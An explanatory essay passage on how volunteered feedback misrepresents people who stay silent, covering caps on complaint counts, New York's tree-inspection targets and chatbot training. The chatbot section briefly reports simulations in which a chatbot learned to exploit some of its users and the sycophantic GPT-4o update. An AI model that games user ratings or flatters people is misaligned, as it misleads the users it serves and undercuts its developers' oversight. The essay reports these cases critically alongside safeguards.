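An operator that cannot afford to collect new feedback can at least count the people who sent its existing feedback, not just the messages. Suppose 10 enthusiasts each send an app developer 50 requests for a dark color scheme, and 200 people each report once that the app crashes. The developer has 500 messages about the color scheme and 200 about the crashes, even though 20 times as many people reported the crashes. Neither count includes another 400 people who cannot log in and have given up without writing.

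| Counting rule | Dark colors | Crashes | Login fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| At most 5 messages per person | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| One message per person | 10 | 200 | 0 |

Any cap below 20 messages per person puts the crashes first. But a cap at any level doesn't help the 400 people who are locked out, even though their problem affects the most people.

A cap can also exclude valid complaints from someone with good reason to complain often. If a wheelchair user reports 40 different broken curb ramps, a rule of one report per person would discard 39 of those reports. FixMyStreet's busiest user sent more than 2,000 genuine reports. Caps make sense when repeated messages express the same wish, as the requests for dark colors do, but the operator should count faults when each message identifies a different one.

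A courier who has an app open all day may see 20 crashes in a week when most people see one. Counting all 20 exaggerates how many people have the problem, while counting only one hides how badly it affects the courier. The app's developer could report both numbers, or measure crashes per hour of use from the app's logs, which also cover people who never complain.

A city that merges duplicate reports avoids sending three crews to one fallen tree, but it should still record the number of callers. Several independent callers may indicate a more serious hazard, and Liu and colleagues could not have estimated reporting rates without the duplicates.

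Counting people also requires knowing who they are. One person can open several accounts, and 311 accepts anonymous calls. Requiring a verified name would make the cap harder to evade, but it might drive away residents who distrust the city. *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of research on online reviews, describes the same trade-off, in which strict verification reduces fake reviews but can worsen selection bias.

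In chatbot training, a cap on ratings per user would limit the damage one person could do by rating thousands of answers. It would not have helped in the simulations where a chatbot learned to exploit 2% of its users, because the problem did not depend on those users giving more ratings than anyone else.

### Redesigning New York's response targets

Complaints are useful for finding faults but a poor guide to which neighborhood has the most, so a city can set its repair priorities by other means. One way is through its response targets, often called service level agreements, in which the city commits to handling a certain share of requests within a set time. Philadelphia and San Francisco, for example, aim to repair 90% of potholes within three days.

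New York's published targets for trees bear little relation to what its parks department does. The target is 14 days for a hazard and 8 for illegal tree damage, but inspectors generally get to hazards sooner, as they should. Other cities base targets on past performance. Houston's policy is to set each target at a level that departments met 90% of the time in past periods. Such targets are realistic, but if one neighborhood has always waited longer, its longer wait becomes part of the official standard.

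Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, started from the results a city might want and worked back to the targets it could achieve. With advice from the parks department, they built a simulation that works as follows:

1. It takes the 75,076 inspection requests from 2019, on the days they arrived, and the number of inspections the city carried out each day.
2. It divides each day's inspections among the five boroughs, and then among types of problem, according to a chosen policy.
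3. At regular intervals it drops some of the waiting requests, because the city cannot inspect them all.
4. It scores the outcome, and a search program uses the scores to propose better policies.

The score for each type of problem in each borough is

cost = w × [πz + 100(1 − π)]

Here w is the importance of the problem, π is the share of requests inspected and z is the median wait in days. A request that the city never inspects counts as a wait of 100 days. Hazards have w = 10, so if the city inspects 80% of them with a median wait of 2 days, the formula gives 10 × (1.6 + 20) = 216. Halving the wait lowers this only to 208, but inspecting 90% of hazards with the same 2-day wait lowers it to 118.

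This formula strongly affects the results. Under the best-scoring policies, the city inspects around 90% of hazards and ignores up to 80% or 90% of some less urgent requests, such as pruning, in many boroughs. Liu and Garg acknowledge that a city might find this unacceptable and say it would then have to change the formula, which would lengthen waits elsewhere.

They measured each policy's efficiency by its total cost across all requests, and its equity by the gap in cost between the worst-served and best-served boroughs, added up over the types of problem. They designed the policies using 2019 data and tested them on requests from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2020, when a tropical storm overwhelmed normal operations. In the table, 1.00 is what the city's actual inspections achieved in the test year, and lower is better.

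| Year | Measure | Most efficient policy | Balanced policy | Most equitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Total cost | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 2019 | Gap between boroughs | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 2021 | Total cost | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 2021 | Gap between boroughs | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 2022 | Total cost | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2022 | Gap between boroughs | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

In 2019, the most equitable policy did about 13% worse on the efficiency measure than the most efficient one. The balanced policy did only 1% worse and still achieved nearly all of the reduction in the gap. Equity required little loss of efficiency here because a borough with very long waits also adds a lot to the citywide total, so shortening those waits improves both measures.

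All three policies beat the city's actual record in both later years, but their ranking was less stable. In 2021, the policy designed for equity was also the most efficient, and in 2022 the balanced policy had the smallest gap. A city could be somewhat confident that these policies would improve on its past practice, but much less confident that any one of them was the best.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the table compares simulated inspections with real ones. Simulated inspectors do not have to group nearby trees into one trip or deal with a colleague's absence. The simulation ends at the inspection, so it does not show whether repairs would happen sooner.

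A more basic limitation is that waits are measured from when someone reports the tree. The balanced policy gives Manhattan 9.1% of inspections, up from 7.2%, and cuts Queens's share from 39.6% to 38.6%. If Manhattan's residents do report damage much faster, this could shrink the gap in waits for inspection while widening the gap in how long dangerous trees stay up. Liu and Garg say a city could add estimated reporting delays to the simulation, but they did not do so.

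Liu and Garg presented their findings to the parks department's staff twice in 2024. In a 2026 update to their paper, they write that the department is still redesigning its targets and that "our insights have not been incorporated". The department is also centralizing control of its inspectors, though in the simulation, sharing inspectors freely across boroughs made the service only about 5% more efficient than dividing them well among them.

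### Checks on chatbot training

AI companies can also add a reward signal that doesn't come from users' reactions, such as the judgments of paid annotators. This is the most common safeguard, and Meta's team for AI characters reported in 2026 that it used annotators' judgments as its main reward. The GPT-4o update showed that such a signal helps only while it has enough weight, which a company has to check by testing all its changes together. Annotators are not a random sample of users either, so the model can end up reflecting their tastes instead of those of the people who press thumbs-up.

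Tests that can block a launch do not depend on anyone's ratings. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's blocking safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and it measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI later promised that problems with a model's behavior, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, could block a launch.

Such tests can only find faults that somebody has thought to look for. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally for some time but had no test for it before release. Complaints and hands-on testing are still needed to find faults that no test covers. Once a fault is known, a test can measure it for every kind of user, including those who would never have complained.

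The volunteers in OpenAI's planned "alpha" tests are self-selected, so a sensible rule would let them delay a launch but not justify one.

Trials on randomly chosen users only partly avoid that problem, because the few who press a rating button may still be unusual. Asking everyone in the trial the same question would be slower but would give quieter users more say.

### Who speaks for the silent?

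Correcting for people who don't complain gives officials and developers a lot of discretion. An official who believes that quiet residents want more inspections, or a developer who believes that quiet users want a less chatty model, can claim to be acting for them, and those people are by definition not objecting. A complaint at least comes from a real person who wanted something. On Staten Island, a statistical model estimated that three apartment buildings for elderly people had many unreported heating problems, but the buildings may simply have had good boilers.

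Acting on raw counts also involves a guess about people who don't complain. A city that sends crews wherever most people complain is assuming that neighborhoods with few complaints have few problems. A company that trains on heart reactions is assuming that everyone else would like what the people who leave them like. These assumptions attract less criticism because nobody has to write them down, but they were often wrong in the cases researchers could check.

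This reply is strongest where the operator can test its guess, as when an inspector visits homes on Staten Island and measures the temperature. It is weaker for matters of taste. No inspection can establish how friendly a chatbot should be, so the company has to ask people. The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. An unnecessary heating inspection wastes an hour, but if Portland corrected for uneven complaints by searching for overgrown lawns that neighbors had ignored, it would fine people whom nobody had wanted to punish.

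Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that asking more people is not enough for questions like these. ChatGPT's feedback buttons collect isolated reactions to single answers. Users cannot see each other's reasons, change their minds after a discussion or object to the purpose of the system. A more diverse group using the same buttons would face the same limits. The researchers favor public deliberation, in which people affected by a system discuss it with each other and with its developers before reaching a view.

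By 2024, several AI companies had experimented with public input. OpenAI funded research on "democratic inputs", Anthropic used a public process to draft principles for Claude, and Meta held community forums on rules for generative AI. Google's STELA project comes closest to seeking out people missing from volunteered feedback, because it held discussions with historically underrepresented groups in the United States.

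Cooper and Zafiroglu also criticize these efforts. Most are based on the assumption that participants can and should agree. This suits a company that needs a single set of rules, but it may hide real disagreements. The efforts also come late, when participants can influence how a model answers but not what the company builds or why. Cooper and Zafiroglu would prefer lasting arrangements with institutions that represent affected people, starting with workshops in fields such as education, health care and journalism. They concede that it would be difficult to fund this work and to turn local discussions into changes to a model used worldwide.

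Deliberation has its own selection problem, because people with a free evening and confidence in public speaking are more likely to take part. Inviting participants at random and paying them for their time would help, but many people will still decline, as many did when Airbnb offered coupons.
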